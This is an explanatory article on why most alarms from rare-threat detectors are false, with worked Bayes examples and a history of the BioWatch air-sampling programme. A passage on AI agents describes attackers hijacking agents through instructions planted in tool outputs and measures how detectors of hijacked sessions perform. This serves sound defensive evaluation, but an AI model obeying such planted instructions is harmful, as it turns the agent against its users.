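# False alarms and base rates in AI systems built to detect catastrophic threats

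## Detection systems and why most alarms about rare threats are false

A threat-detection system is a combination of instruments, software and people that monitors ordinary events for signs of a rare and dangerous one. Governments, public-health agencies and companies use such systems to detect biological attacks, new pandemics, severe cyberattacks and, more recently, dangerous use of AI models. A city can sample its air for decades without an attack, and almost everyone who asks an AI model about viruses has a harmless reason. When threats are this rare, nearly every alarm is false, even if the detector is very accurate by ordinary standards, because a small error rate across so many harmless events produces far more false alarms than there are threats to detect. This is true of both laboratory tests and neural networks.

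Most of these systems follow the same chain. The operator collects data. A detector, which may be a chemical test, a statistical rule or a trained model, flags the cases that resemble the threat. Somebody then tries to confirm the alarm with another test or a closer look, an official or a manager decides what it means, and the organisation acts, perhaps by handing out antibiotics, disconnecting a server or closing an account. Five kinds of detector cover most of the ground:

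- Air samplers pull air through filters in public places, and laboratories test the filters for the DNA of dangerous microbes.
- Illness surveillance programmes search records such as emergency visits for unusual patterns of sickness.
- Wastewater sequencing programmes read the genetic material in sewage to find viruses that are new or that somebody has engineered.
- Network intrusion detectors scan computer traffic and logs for signs of a break-in.
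- AI misuse classifiers, which are models that score an input as harmful or harmless, screen what people ask of AI systems.

False alarms cause problems in the newest of these systems as well as the oldest. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 the AI company Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives, but kept blocking work in fields such as virology that can serve both medicine and weapons.

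### Measuring a detector

A detector examines cases. Depending on the system, a case is an air filter, a day of hospital records, a network connection or a conversation. Each case either contains a real threat or does not, and the detector either flags it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes:

| | Threat present | No threat present |
|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alarm | True alarms (a) | False alarms (b) |
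| Detector raises no alarm | Missed threats (c) | Harmless cases passed (d) |

Five quantities follow from the counts in the table.

- The base rate is the share of all examined cases that contain a real threat: (a + c) / (a + b + c + d).
- Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the detector flags: a / (a + c). Machine-learning researchers call it recall.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags: b / (b + d). Specificity is one minus this rate.
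- Precision is the share of alarms that are real threats: a / (a + b). Epidemiologists call it positive predictive value.
- The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. It measures how strongly one alarm should shift belief towards a threat.

Sensitivity depends only on the left-hand column and the false-positive rate only on the right-hand one. A manufacturer can therefore measure both in a laboratory, using any number of contaminated and clean samples in any proportion. Precision is calculated from the top row, which includes both columns, so it depends on how many threats and harmless cases the detector encounters in use. Laboratory tests can't determine those numbers in advance.

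### Bayes' rule in odds form

The link between these quantities takes two lines to derive. Suppose a detector examines N cases and the base rate is p. It will raise about N × p × sensitivity true alarms, and about N × (1 − p) × false-positive rate false ones. Divide the first number by the second and N cancels:

true alarms / false alarms = [p / (1 − p)] × [sensitivity / false-positive rate]

The left-hand side is the odds that a given alarm is real. On the right, p / (1 − p) is the odds of a threat before anyone saw the alarm, and the second bracket is the likelihood ratio. Hence:

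odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which here is the precision.

Breast-cancer screening is the textbook case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI advice, gives a base rate of 1% for women over 40 and a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The odds of cancer before the test are 1 to 99. A positive result multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the 80% sensitivity divided by the 10% false positive rate, or 8. The odds are then 8 to 99, so only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer.

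Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms when the threat is much rarer. Suppose the threat is present in one case per million, and the detector has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a million cases, the detector will almost certainly flag the one threat, but it will also flag about 1,000 of the 999,999 harmless cases. About one alarm in a thousand is therefore real, which is a precision of about 0.1%. The odds form gives the same answer, since odds of 1 to 999,999 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 990 are roughly 1 to 1,010.

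An engineer who wanted to improve this detector might start with the threats it misses. Raising sensitivity from 99% to a perfect 100% lifts the likelihood ratio from 990 to 1,000, and one alarm in 1,001 is then real instead of one in 1,011. That is worth having for the sake of the one threat in a hundred that would otherwise slip through, but it does nothing noticeable for the meaning of an alarm. The false-positive rate is what matters there. With sensitivity held at 99%, the figures for a million cases run as follows:

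| False-positive rate | False alarms per million cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 91% |

For an alarm to be as likely true as false, the designers have to reduce the false-positive rate to about the base rate. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) states more generally that the likelihood ratio must be at least the desired odds that an alarm is true, multiplied by the odds against the threat before the alarm. If a threat is present in 1% of cases, the ratio must be at least 99 for half the alarms to be real, and at least 891 for nine in ten to be real. If the threat is present in one case in a million, the ratio must be at least 999,999 for half the alarms to be real.

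Pollanen studies the scoring tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit violence before trial. Violent re-arrest happens in 2% to 5% of cases in most jurisdictions. At 3%, a tool would need a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half of its positive predictions to be correct, and existing tools have ratios between 2 and 6, according to published evidence. The result holds for any method of classification, including human judgement. The threats that biological and cyber detectors look for are much rarer than violent re-arrest.

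### Why headline scores can look excellent

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, is a poor measure of how well it detects rare threats. The detector in the example makes about 1,000 mistakes in a million cases, so it is 99.9% accurate. A detector that never raises an alarm would score higher, at 99.9999%, because its only mistake would be missing the one real threat.

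*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) compares a classifier's performance on two sets of 20 cases. The classifier is right 60% of the time on both positive and negative cases. With ten positives and ten negatives, its precision is 0.6. With five positives and 15 negatives, an imbalance of only three to one, precision falls to 0.33, while accuracy, sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.6.

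Researchers more often report the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more threats but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarizes it in one number, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1.0 for a perfect detector. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen threat gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case.

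Neither axis of the ROC plot depends on the base rate, so the curve is the same whether threats make up half the cases or a millionth of them. The example detector, with its 99% and 0.1%, would sit almost exactly in the top left-hand corner, and any ROC curve through that point has an area of at least 0.989. If threats are a millionth of cases, a precision of 50% or better requires a false-positive rate within the first millionth of the horizontal axis. On a plot ten centimetres wide, that is a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, which is too small for a reader to see.

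AI agents use tools such as mail clients and web browsers, and an attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in the text that a tool returns. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls and flag hijacked sessions. One of their simpler detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, which many papers would present as a good result. At its working threshold, it found 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions, a likelihood ratio of only about 4. If 2% of sessions were under attack, its precision would be 0.076, with about 12 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision would drop to 0.004. Another detector had an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 0.238 at the 2% rate, though it found fewer of the attacks.

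Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied the share. A company would expect successful attacks in far fewer than 16% of its agents' sessions, so any precision figures from those tests overstate the precision the detectors would have in real use. The paper notes that Stefan Axelsson described the same effect for network intrusion detection in 2000.

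Rescaling the scores afterwards does not help a detector separate threats from harmless cases. Developers often recalibrate a model so that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps the cases in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each threshold unchanged. After recalibration, the example detector's alarms will correctly read "0.1%" instead of "99%", which is a real gain, but the same thousand harmless cases will remain above the threshold.

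Precision-recall curves deal with part of the problem. They plot precision against sensitivity across all thresholds, and a detector that guesses at random has a precision equal to the base rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend them for imbalanced data because precision is easy to interpret, since a precision of 0.33 means that a third of the alarms are right.

Researchers commonly recommend the area under the precision-recall curve over the area under the ROC curve for comparing models when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They show mathematically that the precision-recall measure is not in general better in such cases, and that it can favour improvements for subgroups in which positives are more frequent. After reviewing more than 1.5 million papers, they found that researchers often say it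 is better without a citation, or cite papers that do not argue for it.

Both sides can be right, because choosing the better of two models is a different task from predicting how often the chosen model's alarms will be correct. The second task requires some measure of precision. But a precision-recall curve depends on the base rate of the test set, so a curve drawn from data in which half the cases are threats is as misleading as any ROC curve. Recomputing precision at the base rate expected in use solves this problem and requires only the sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the formula above.

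The choice of detector can depend on that calculation. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector. If 1% of images in a stream were synthetic, the single detector's precision would be 0.57 and the ensemble's 0.13, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was more than nine times as high. This reversed the practical conclusion of the paper's comparison.

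The number of alarms per week is a cruder figure but often even more useful. It equals the flag rate (the share of all cases that the detector flags) multiplied by the number of cases the detector examines in a week. When threats are rare, the flag rate is almost the same as the false-positive rate, so an operator can predict the workload without knowing the base rate. If the example detector examined a million cases a week, it would raise about 1,000 alarms. Investigating each for half an hour would take 500 hours, or a dozen people working full time, and they would find one real threat in an average week. At the 2% attack rate, the simpler detector of Abbasi and colleagues would send an analyst 203 of every 1,000 sessions, about 15 of which would be real attacks.

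### What counts as one case

A false-positive rate of 0.1% means little without a stated unit, because the same equipment has quite different rates per reading, per person, and per day of monitoring a city.

In an invented example, a city runs 30 air samplers and tests one filter from each every day. The test wrongly flags one clean filter in a thousand. An attack happens once a century and contaminates three filters, and the test has a 90% chance of catching each one. The example assumes that test errors are independent.

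| | Counted per filter | Counted per city-day |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 365,250 | 1 in 36,525 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 99.9% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 3% |
| Precision | 0.25% | 0.09% |

All of these figures are correct and describe the same system. A vendor could quote the 0.1%, but the mayor, who has to decide each morning whether something is wrong, faces the 3%, or about eleven days a year with at least one false alarm. Using many filters also raises sensitivity, because an attack that reaches three filters gives the laboratory three chances to find it. If the errors are not independent, for example because a harmless soil microbe blows across several samplers on one windy day, the false alarms fall on fewer days, but those days are more alarming because several filters test positive at once.

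Software that scores many small steps has the same problem. One monitor tested by Abbasi and colleagues judges each action of an AI agent separately and flags the whole session if any action looks wrong. If the errors were independent, a 1% false-positive rate per action would cause the monitor to flag about 18% of harmless 20-action sessions.

A false alert that is very unlikely for any one person can become almost certain when a system screens a whole population. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks each person against 1,000 suspicious indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one indicator, so they match five on average by luck alone, and their chance of matching at least 15 is 0.0226%. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators named in advance is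 far smaller, around one in 10^35, but a designer who quoted that figure would understate the risk of false alerts, because the system counts any 15 of the 1,000. In a city of a million innocent people, it would produce about 226 false alerts on average, and the probability that it flags nobody is effectively zero.

Any comparison between detectors must therefore use the same unit for all of them. The most useful unit is usually the one somebody has to act on.

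### Base-rate neglect

This reasoning does not come naturally, even to people whose work depends on it. The psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) warned in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that designers and users of diagnostic tests judged a test by its hit rate and paid too little attention to how common the condition was. A clinician should trust a rare verdict such as "suicidal" less than a common one.

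In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) measured the error in a laboratory experiment. They told 85 people that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five sketches and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. By Bayes' rule, the second group's odds should have been 5.44 times the first group's for any sketch. If the first group's estimate was 50%, for example, the second group's should have been about 84%. The average estimates were actually 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

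When participants were asked about a man they knew nothing about, they correctly used the base rate their group had been given and answered 30% or 70%. But both groups answered 50% after reading a sketch written to contain no clue about the man's profession, so even worthless evidence was enough to make them ignore the base rate. An alarm from an expensive instrument is much more impressive than such a sketch, so one would expect it to make people ignore the base rate at least as easily.

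In the simplest version of the problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time reports that it was Green. The odds of a Green cab before the testimony are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, so the odds afterwards are 12 to 17. The probability that the cab was Green is therefore 41%, which means the witness is more likely wrong than right despite being generally reliable. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) found that participants' median answer was 80%, the same as the witness's accuracy. Only about a tenth of them came near 41%.

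Bar-Hillel tried many variations and concluded that people ignore the base rate because they think it is irrelevant, not because they cannot combine two uncertain pieces of information. The figure for cabs in general seems to have no bearing on this particular cab. People began to use the base rate when her problems gave it a causal connection to the outcome. People may make the same mistake with detectors, because the fact that almost no filters contain anthrax also seems irrelevant to the filter that has tested positive.

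Even trained professionals often misjudge what a positive test result means. According to *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, clinicians who receive a test's properties as probabilities often mistake its sensitivity for its precision, and only about 10% work out the right answer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) argued in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* that people reason better with counts of cases than with percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46% of physicians reached the correct answer when given counts, though more than half still got it wrong. Psychologists have argued for nearly two decades about why counts help. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, a review of the debate, finds general agreement that people do better when they can see which cases are subsets of which. For example, "one real threat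 among 1,000 alarms" shows how few of the alarms are real, which "99% sensitivity" does not reveal.

### Limits of the argument

An alarm that is probably false can still be useful, because it raises the estimated probability of a threat. The example detector's alarm raises it from one in a million to one in a thousand. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* gives a medical example in which a positive scan raises a patient's chance of a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, from 5% to about 15%. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an anthrax release may well justify a second test, which would start from a much higher probability than the first did. Whether it justifies more than that depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting.

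The argument is weaker where it relies on the base rate, because nobody knows the base rate for many of these threats. *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?* observes that the prior probability in the medical example is uncontroversial because there are data on how many people have the disease. No comparable record exists for engineered pandemics. Even where records exist, people may badly misjudge the base rate. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, the median physician put the probability of breast cancer before any test at 10%, while the evidence supported 0.2%. Someone who starts with a figure 50 times too high will overestimate the chance that an alarm is real, even if they apply the formula correctly.

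For the example detector, a base rate of one in 10,000 gives a precision of 9%, and one in 100 million gives 0.001%, so an analyst may be unable to state the precision within a factor of several thousand. The conclusion that most alarms are false depends much less on the exact base rate. With a likelihood ratio of 990, an alarm is more likely false than true as long as the base rate is below about one in a thousand. Even without a good estimate of how often biological attacks happen, one can be confident that fewer than one air filter in a thousand contains material from an attack.

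Base rates also differ from place to place and change over time. Pollanen notes that the rate of violent re-arrest before trial is 2% to 5% in most American jurisdictions but often below 2% in New York City, while the rate of re-arrest for any offence is 20% to 30%. A tool validated on re-arrest for any offence will look far better at predicting violent re-arrest than it is. For threats that come from people, the base rate shifts with events, so the same alarm deserves more weight in a week when intelligence agencies have warned of an attack.

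The false-positive rate, like the base rate, varies between settings, because it depends on which harmless cases the detector is given. Abbasi and colleagues separated ordinary harmless sessions from "hard negatives", a tougher class of harmless session in their test data. Their simpler detector flagged 12% of the ordinary sessions and 39% of the hard negatives. With the attack rate fixed at 2%, precision was 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all of them were hard negatives. An operator who moves a detector to a new city, hospital or group of users should therefore expect the false-positive rate to change along with the base rate, and has to measure it again on local data.

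## Air sampling for biological attacks: the record of BioWatch

BioWatch, a network of air samplers in more than 30 American cities, has monitored the air for biological attacks since 2003 and has never detected one. It is meant to detect a large release of germs before anyone feels ill, while there is still time to hand out antibiotics. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) manages the programme and local agencies operate it. President George W. Bush announced it in January 2003, after the anthrax letters of 2001 had infected 22 people and killed five. Within 80 days, DHS had samplers in 20 metropolitan areas.

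### From air filter to decision

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the routine in *Biosurveillance* (2015):

1. A vacuum pump draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours. There are about 600 of these samplers, most of them outdoors.
2. A technician removes the filter by hand and takes it to a state or local public health laboratory, which takes up to four hours.
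3. The laboratory extracts DNA from whatever the filter has caught and runs one screening test for each of five threat agents. If a screening test is positive, the laboratory runs several more tests, which look for other stretches of the same microbe's DNA. This work takes up to eight hours.
4. If the extra tests are positive too, the laboratory declares a BioWatch Actionable Result, or BAR, which obliges officials to consider a response.

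A BAR therefore comes between 12 and 36 hours after a sampler catches the microbe.

The laboratory test is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA. Each cycle doubles the number of copies, so a single fragment becomes about a billion after 30 cycles. A trace of a microbe is therefore enough for a positive result. But PCR also copies DNA from dead microbes, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that a BAR does not show that anything on the filter was alive.

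Mike Walter, then the BioWatch programme manager, described the next steps at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Enhancing BioWatch Capabilities Through Technology and Collaboration* (2017). Laboratory specialists hold a technical conference call, and federal, state and local officials hold a national one. If they conclude the microbe occurs naturally in the area, they take no emergency action, though they may ask hospitals and vets to watch for cases. If they conclude somebody released it, they take more samples, declare an emergency and distribute drugs.

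*BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011), a report by a committee of the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, noted that officials may know only which sampler was positive, what the weather was like and which microbe the laboratory found. Further samples and hospital data can take another day or two. In a real attack, health departments might have to get antibiotics to several million people within two or three days, so waiting for more evidence could use up most of the warning time.

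### About 160 alarms and no attack

GAO counted 149 BARs from 2003 through 2014, and investigators linked none of them to an attack or a threat to public health. Walter later reported 160 BARs from more than 2 million samples between 2003 and 2016.

Those figures give a flag rate of at most 0.008%, or one filter in 12,500. Since there was no known attack in those years, this is also the best available estimate of the false-positive rate, which means BioWatch correctly passed at least 99.992% of harmless filters. The imaginary detector in the previous section, with its false-positive rate of 0.1%, would have raised more than twelve times as many false alarms. But BioWatch's precision was zero, because none of the 160 alarms was real. If one attack had set off ten samplers, still only ten of 170 alarms, or 6%, would have been real.

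Even after 160 alarms without an attack, the next one could be real. When something has not happened in n independent trials, statisticians put the upper limit of its probability at about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which for BioWatch is just under 2%. This limit is rough because the alarms were not really independent, but the record would not have supported an official's belief that a new BAR was more likely than not to be an attack.

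The alarms came to about one a month nationwide, or one per city every two or three years. Officials settled some within hours, but others took up to a week. The programme cost nearly $87 million in the 2015 fiscal year, or about $145,000 per sampler. That is about $400 per filter if each sampler's filter goes to the laboratory once a day.

The alarms did not arrive at a steady rate. The Los Angeles Times, in *The biodefender that cries wolf* (2012), reported that federal agencies had documented 56 false alarms through 2008. Combining that figure with the two official counts gives a rough history:

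| Period | BARs | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2008 | 56 | 9 |
| 2009–2012 | 93 | 23 |
| 2013–2014 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015–2016 | about 11 | 5 or 6 |

The last row assumes that Walter's 160 is an exact count, but it may be a round number. GAO described the variation in the earlier years as large and unexplained. The two empty years are easier to explain because they followed a series of changes to the laboratory tests.

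### Harmless relatives of a dangerous bacterium

All 149 BARs in GAO's count came from the tests for two kinds of bacteria. Some were for *Brucella*, which mainly infects cattle, but most were for *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularemia, or "rabbit fever", a potentially fatal disease that antibiotics readily cure. Experts attribute the *Francisella* alarms to a harmless related bacterium that lives in the environment.

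A PCR test detects a short sequence of DNA, not a whole microbe. If a harmless relative of the target microbe carries the same sequence, the test also comes back positive, and repeating it gives the same result. Testing for additional sequences helps only if the relative lacks at least one of them. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to look for these relatives in city air, so nobody knew how common they were there. A test could therefore have performed very well on every strain in a laboratory's collection and still have produced false alarms in the field.

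Officials had some warning from the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, where a prototype of the system reported anthrax at the airport. Four repeat tests agreed before a final round came back negative. The Los Angeles Times reports that nobody identified the cause. JASON, a panel of defence science advisers, was surprised that no one had formally studied the incident, and it called a blanket national deployment unrealistic. Another group of scientists had been measuring how often certain germs appear in nature, which would have shown what filters normally pick up when there is no attack. Officials disbanded that group in the rush to deploy.

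GAO lists the later corrections:

- In March 2008, BioWatch stopped testing for *Brucella*, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had moved it to a lower threat category. This removed a source of false alarms, though that was not the purpose.
- In August 2011, the programme adopted a stricter cutoff for a positive PCR result. A sample with very little matching DNA needs many cycles before the copies become detectable, so allowing fewer cycles excludes the faintest matches.
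- Between November 2011 and December 2012, laboratories replaced the CDC's screening tests with tests from the Department of Defense, which look for different sequences. They had previously used the CDC's tests for both screening and verification.
- In December 2012, they added verification tests designed to tell disease-causing *Francisella* from the harmless kind.

The stricter cutoff also makes the test more likely to miss a real threat present in small amounts. Better-chosen sequences can in principle reduce false alarms without increasing these misses.

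After the last change there were no BARs through 2014. GAO did not analyse whether the changes caused the drop, and because the number of BARs had risen and fallen before, a short period without any is weak evidence that they did. The National Academies warned that no correction would be permanent, because microbes evolve and new relatives keep appearing, and advised the programme to keep checking its tests against an updated collection of these microbes. If Walter's count is right, the return of BARs in 2015 and 2016 supports this warning.

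### Alerts that officials set aside

Three samplers in Houston tested positive for the tularemia bacterium over three days in October 2003. Agreement between samplers would normally make an attack more credible, but the city's hospitals were reporting no cases. Mary desVignes-Kendrick, the health director, wanted to ask the hospitals in detail about early symptoms, but DHS officials told her not to reveal the disease to doctors and nurses. After a week it was clear that there had been no attack. Researchers later found harmless relatives of the bacterium in the Houston area, which may explain why all three samplers gave false positives.

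In September 2005, filters on and near the National Mall in Washington indicated tularemia after tens of thousands of people had gone there over a weekend for a book festival and an anti-war protest. Federal officials spent days debating whether to do nothing or to quarantine the Mall and call visitors in for checks. They decided not to alert local doctors for fear of causing panic. CDC scientists began alerting hospitals anyway six days after the first results, when many visitors had already gone home. Nobody fell ill. If the alert had been real, the delay would have wasted the early warning that BioWatch exists to provide.

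On the morning of 28 August 2008, an air sampler at the Democratic National Convention in Denver tested positive for tularemia, hours before Barack Obama was due to speak to 80,000 people. The state's own samplers had found nothing, and local hospitals had seen no unusual infections. The Secret Service had placed the positive sampler beside a busy area of television trucks, where traffic could stir up dust, and 12 yards from a tree that attracted squirrels, which can carry the disease. A federal team was ready to take more samples, but its protective suits would have alarmed people at the convention. State workers collected soil and water without conspicuous gear, and tests found no pathogen. Colorado's health department closed the matter at 3 p.m., and Obama spoke on schedule.

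Colorado was right, both because most alarms are false and because its officials had several other sources of evidence, all of which suggested there had been no attack. The officials already had little faith in the sampler. "The only times it goes off, it's wrong," the state's former chief medical officer, Ned Calonge, told the Los Angeles Times.

The newspaper found that by 2012 no state or local health official had ever ordered an evacuation or distributed medicine because of a BioWatch alert. CDC officials had told the White House that they would not rush drugs to a city until further sampling confirmed the alert. Some local officials told the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council committee that they would probably wait for sick patients before acting. This caution is reasonable given the record, but if officials wait for patients, BioWatch becomes an expensive supplement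 to ordinary diagnosis.

The count of BARs understates how often officials faced such decisions. DHS says the Mall results never met its criteria for an alert. The Los Angeles Times describes a sample from the 2008 Super Bowl that tested positive for anthrax and led to a conference call at 2 a.m. If, as GAO found, all 149 BARs came from the *Brucella* and *Francisella* tests, the count does not include that sample.

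### What counts as a false positive

DHS has long denied that these were errors. In February 2004, three weeks after another tularemia alert near the Super Bowl stadium in Houston, DHS official Charles McQueary told a House subcommittee that BioWatch had not yet had a false alarm. In 2012 the department's chief medical officer, Alexander Garza, said that "there has never been a false positive result" (Los Angeles Times, 2012). Walter later put the number of false positives at zero. The department reasoned that the tests had worked because they found the DNA they were designed to find, even if no terrorist had put it there.

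The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council committee disagreed, writing that from an operational point of view these were "BAR false positives" because no bioterrorist attack had caused them. GAO sided with the critics. It reported that CDC officials and others called the BARs false positives, and it used the term itself when describing the changes to the tests.

The two sides were answering different questions. An alarm can correctly detect a DNA sequence that came from a harmless relative instead of the target microbe, or correctly detect the microbe when there has been no attack.

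| What a positive result is supposed to mean | False positives among the 149 BARs | What the definition is good for |
|---|---|---|
| The DNA sequence was on the filter | None, according to DHS | Checking laboratories for contamination and faulty tests |
| The dangerous microbe was on the filter | Probably most | Choosing better sequences to test for |
| Somebody released the microbe | All | Deciding how to respond |

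The department's definition is useful for quality control, because a laboratory director needs to know that a positive result comes from the filter and not from laboratory contamination. Molly Isbell, who coordinated quality assurance for BioWatch, described this use at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Strategies for Effective Improvements to the BioWatch System* (2018). Laboratories run prepared samples alongside the real ones every day, and the programme calculates how often each test gives the wrong answer. Isbell distinguished these errors from false positives in the final decision.

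This definition is of little use to Congress or a mayor, who want to know whether an alarm means an attack. It also claims too much, because if most of the tularemia alarms came from harmless relatives, the dangerous bacterium was not there, and a test sold as a detector of that bacterium produced an analytic false positive. The sequence was present, but that shows only that it was a bad choice for detecting the dangerous bacterium.

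DHS also defended the alarms as useful practice. Three of its administrators told a House subcommittee in 2008 that each incident had let officials exercise their plans and had been a "catalyst for collaboration". This argument has some merit, but a planned exercise would provide the same practice without making anyone consider whether to evacuate a stadium.

### The replacements

DHS began work in 2003 on an automated system, later called Generation 3 or Gen-3. A single unit would sample the air, run PCR and report a result every four to six hours, with no technician needed to collect the filter. Faster results would give more time for treatment and make the system more suitable for airports and underground stations.

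A sampler that ran six to eight tests a day instead of one would also raise six to eight times as many false alarms, unless each test became more reliable. BioWatch's average of 11 BARs a year would rise to about 70 to 90. In practice the increase might be smaller, because one cloud of harmless bacteria could set off several tests in a row, but officials would then see the alarm repeat.

Indoor alarms are harder to handle quietly. Walter recalled a meeting to plan a Gen-3 trial in a Chicago underground station. A city official said that after an alert she would have to send someone in protective equipment to fetch the filter, and that this alone would cause a panic and close the station. According to the Los Angeles Times, federal officials had already shelved plans to put BioWatch in airports because they feared false alarms would empty terminals and ground flights.

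One of the two candidate machines dropped out of the 2010–2011 trials after failing to meet requirements. The newspaper reported that the other could not run unattended for more than a week in Chicago, and that in laboratory tests it detected a microbe only at very high concentrations. Its maker, Northrop Grumman, said it had fixed the problem. Gen-3 would have cost an estimated $3.1 billion over five years. DHS cancelled it in April 2014, after concluding from a study that its advantages over the manual system did not justify the expense.

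A more modest upgrade, the Biodetection Technology Enhancements programme, ended in 2018 because DHS judged it neither technically feasible nor affordable, according to GAO. By then the department was turning to Biological Detection for the 21st Century, or BD21, which was meant to replace BioWatch. BD21 would use sensors and machine learning to recognise unusual changes in the air, rather than searching daily for a few known sequences. This approach depends even more on knowing what normal air contains, which BioWatch's designers had not measured. In November 2021 DHS postponed the main decisions on BD21, and in January 2022 it was still planning to demonstrate a prototype in realistic conditions.

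BD21 did not replace BioWatch. *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (Mauroni, 2026) quotes a November 2026 *New York Times* article that blames the cancelled attempts to modernise the system on a lack of funding. Mauroni, who has followed American biodefence for two decades, adds that DHS could not properly test what companies offered and never persuaded Congress of the need for a better system.

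### The position in 2026

BioWatch is therefore still running, with much the same technology as in 2003. The *New York Times* article reports that experts consider the country's detection technology inefficient and outdated. In the Los Angeles Times' 2015 article *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds*, Richard Ebright, a chemist at Rutgers University, went further and called for the government to abandon the system and start over. GAO's main complaint was that DHS could not show how large an attack BioWatch would reliably detect.

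The programme has defenders outside DHS. Public health officials who spoke to CIDRAP News for *Public health officials respond to critique of BioWatch* (2012) admitted that it was far from perfect but did not want to scrap it. Walter said that local governments were pressing for more samplers and that other cities wanted to join. Another reason the programme survives, according to Mauroni, is that nobody wants the blame for closing a flawed system that might one day have caught an attack. The record of false alarms cannot settle whether to keep BioWatch, because it does not measure how many attacks the system would miss.

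A more recent false alarm occurred at the Pentagon on 11 June 2026. Egitto (2026) wrote in *NOW*, for the local news site ARLnow, that initial reports at around 9 a.m. referred to "a positive anthrax system alert", a suspicious odour and a person with chest pain. By 10:30 about 2,500 people were sheltering in place. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that building monitoring systems had detected an air-quality issue, and later that further testing had "confirmed no hazard exists", according to ABC11's *Pentagon lifts lockdown after air quality scare proves to be false alarm* (2026).

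Parnell's statements confirm an alert and a negative follow-up test, but do not mention anthrax or a broken sensor. Those details come from the initial reports and from unnamed sources. ifeng's *美媒：五角大楼“危险品事故”系传感器系统误报* (2026), a Chinese report that relays CNN, cites sources who said that the sensor detected possible anthrax and that the system was malfunctioning. If they are right, the alarm came from an equipment fault rather than a harmless relative of the anthrax bacterium. Officials did not connect the sensor to BioWatch, and Parnell's description suggests it was the Pentagon's own equipment. The Los Angeles Times mentions several earlier false alarms for anthrax and plague at the Pentagon, from units similar to BioWatch's.

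The Pentagon acted before it had confirmation, which BioWatch cities have avoided doing. It could do so without much disruption because the order affected only part of one building and staff were told to expect test results within one or two hours. Closing the National Mall for six days would have been much more disruptive.

DHS is meanwhile making another attempt at biosurveillance. In September 2026 its Science and Technology Directorate announced plans for large investments in the field, including new test sites and industry partnerships, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*. The same month it opened a prize competition worth nearly $1 million for algorithms that detect biological threats. On 17 November it named eight finalists, who each receive up to $10,000 and advance to the next stage, according to Newsroom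 America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026).

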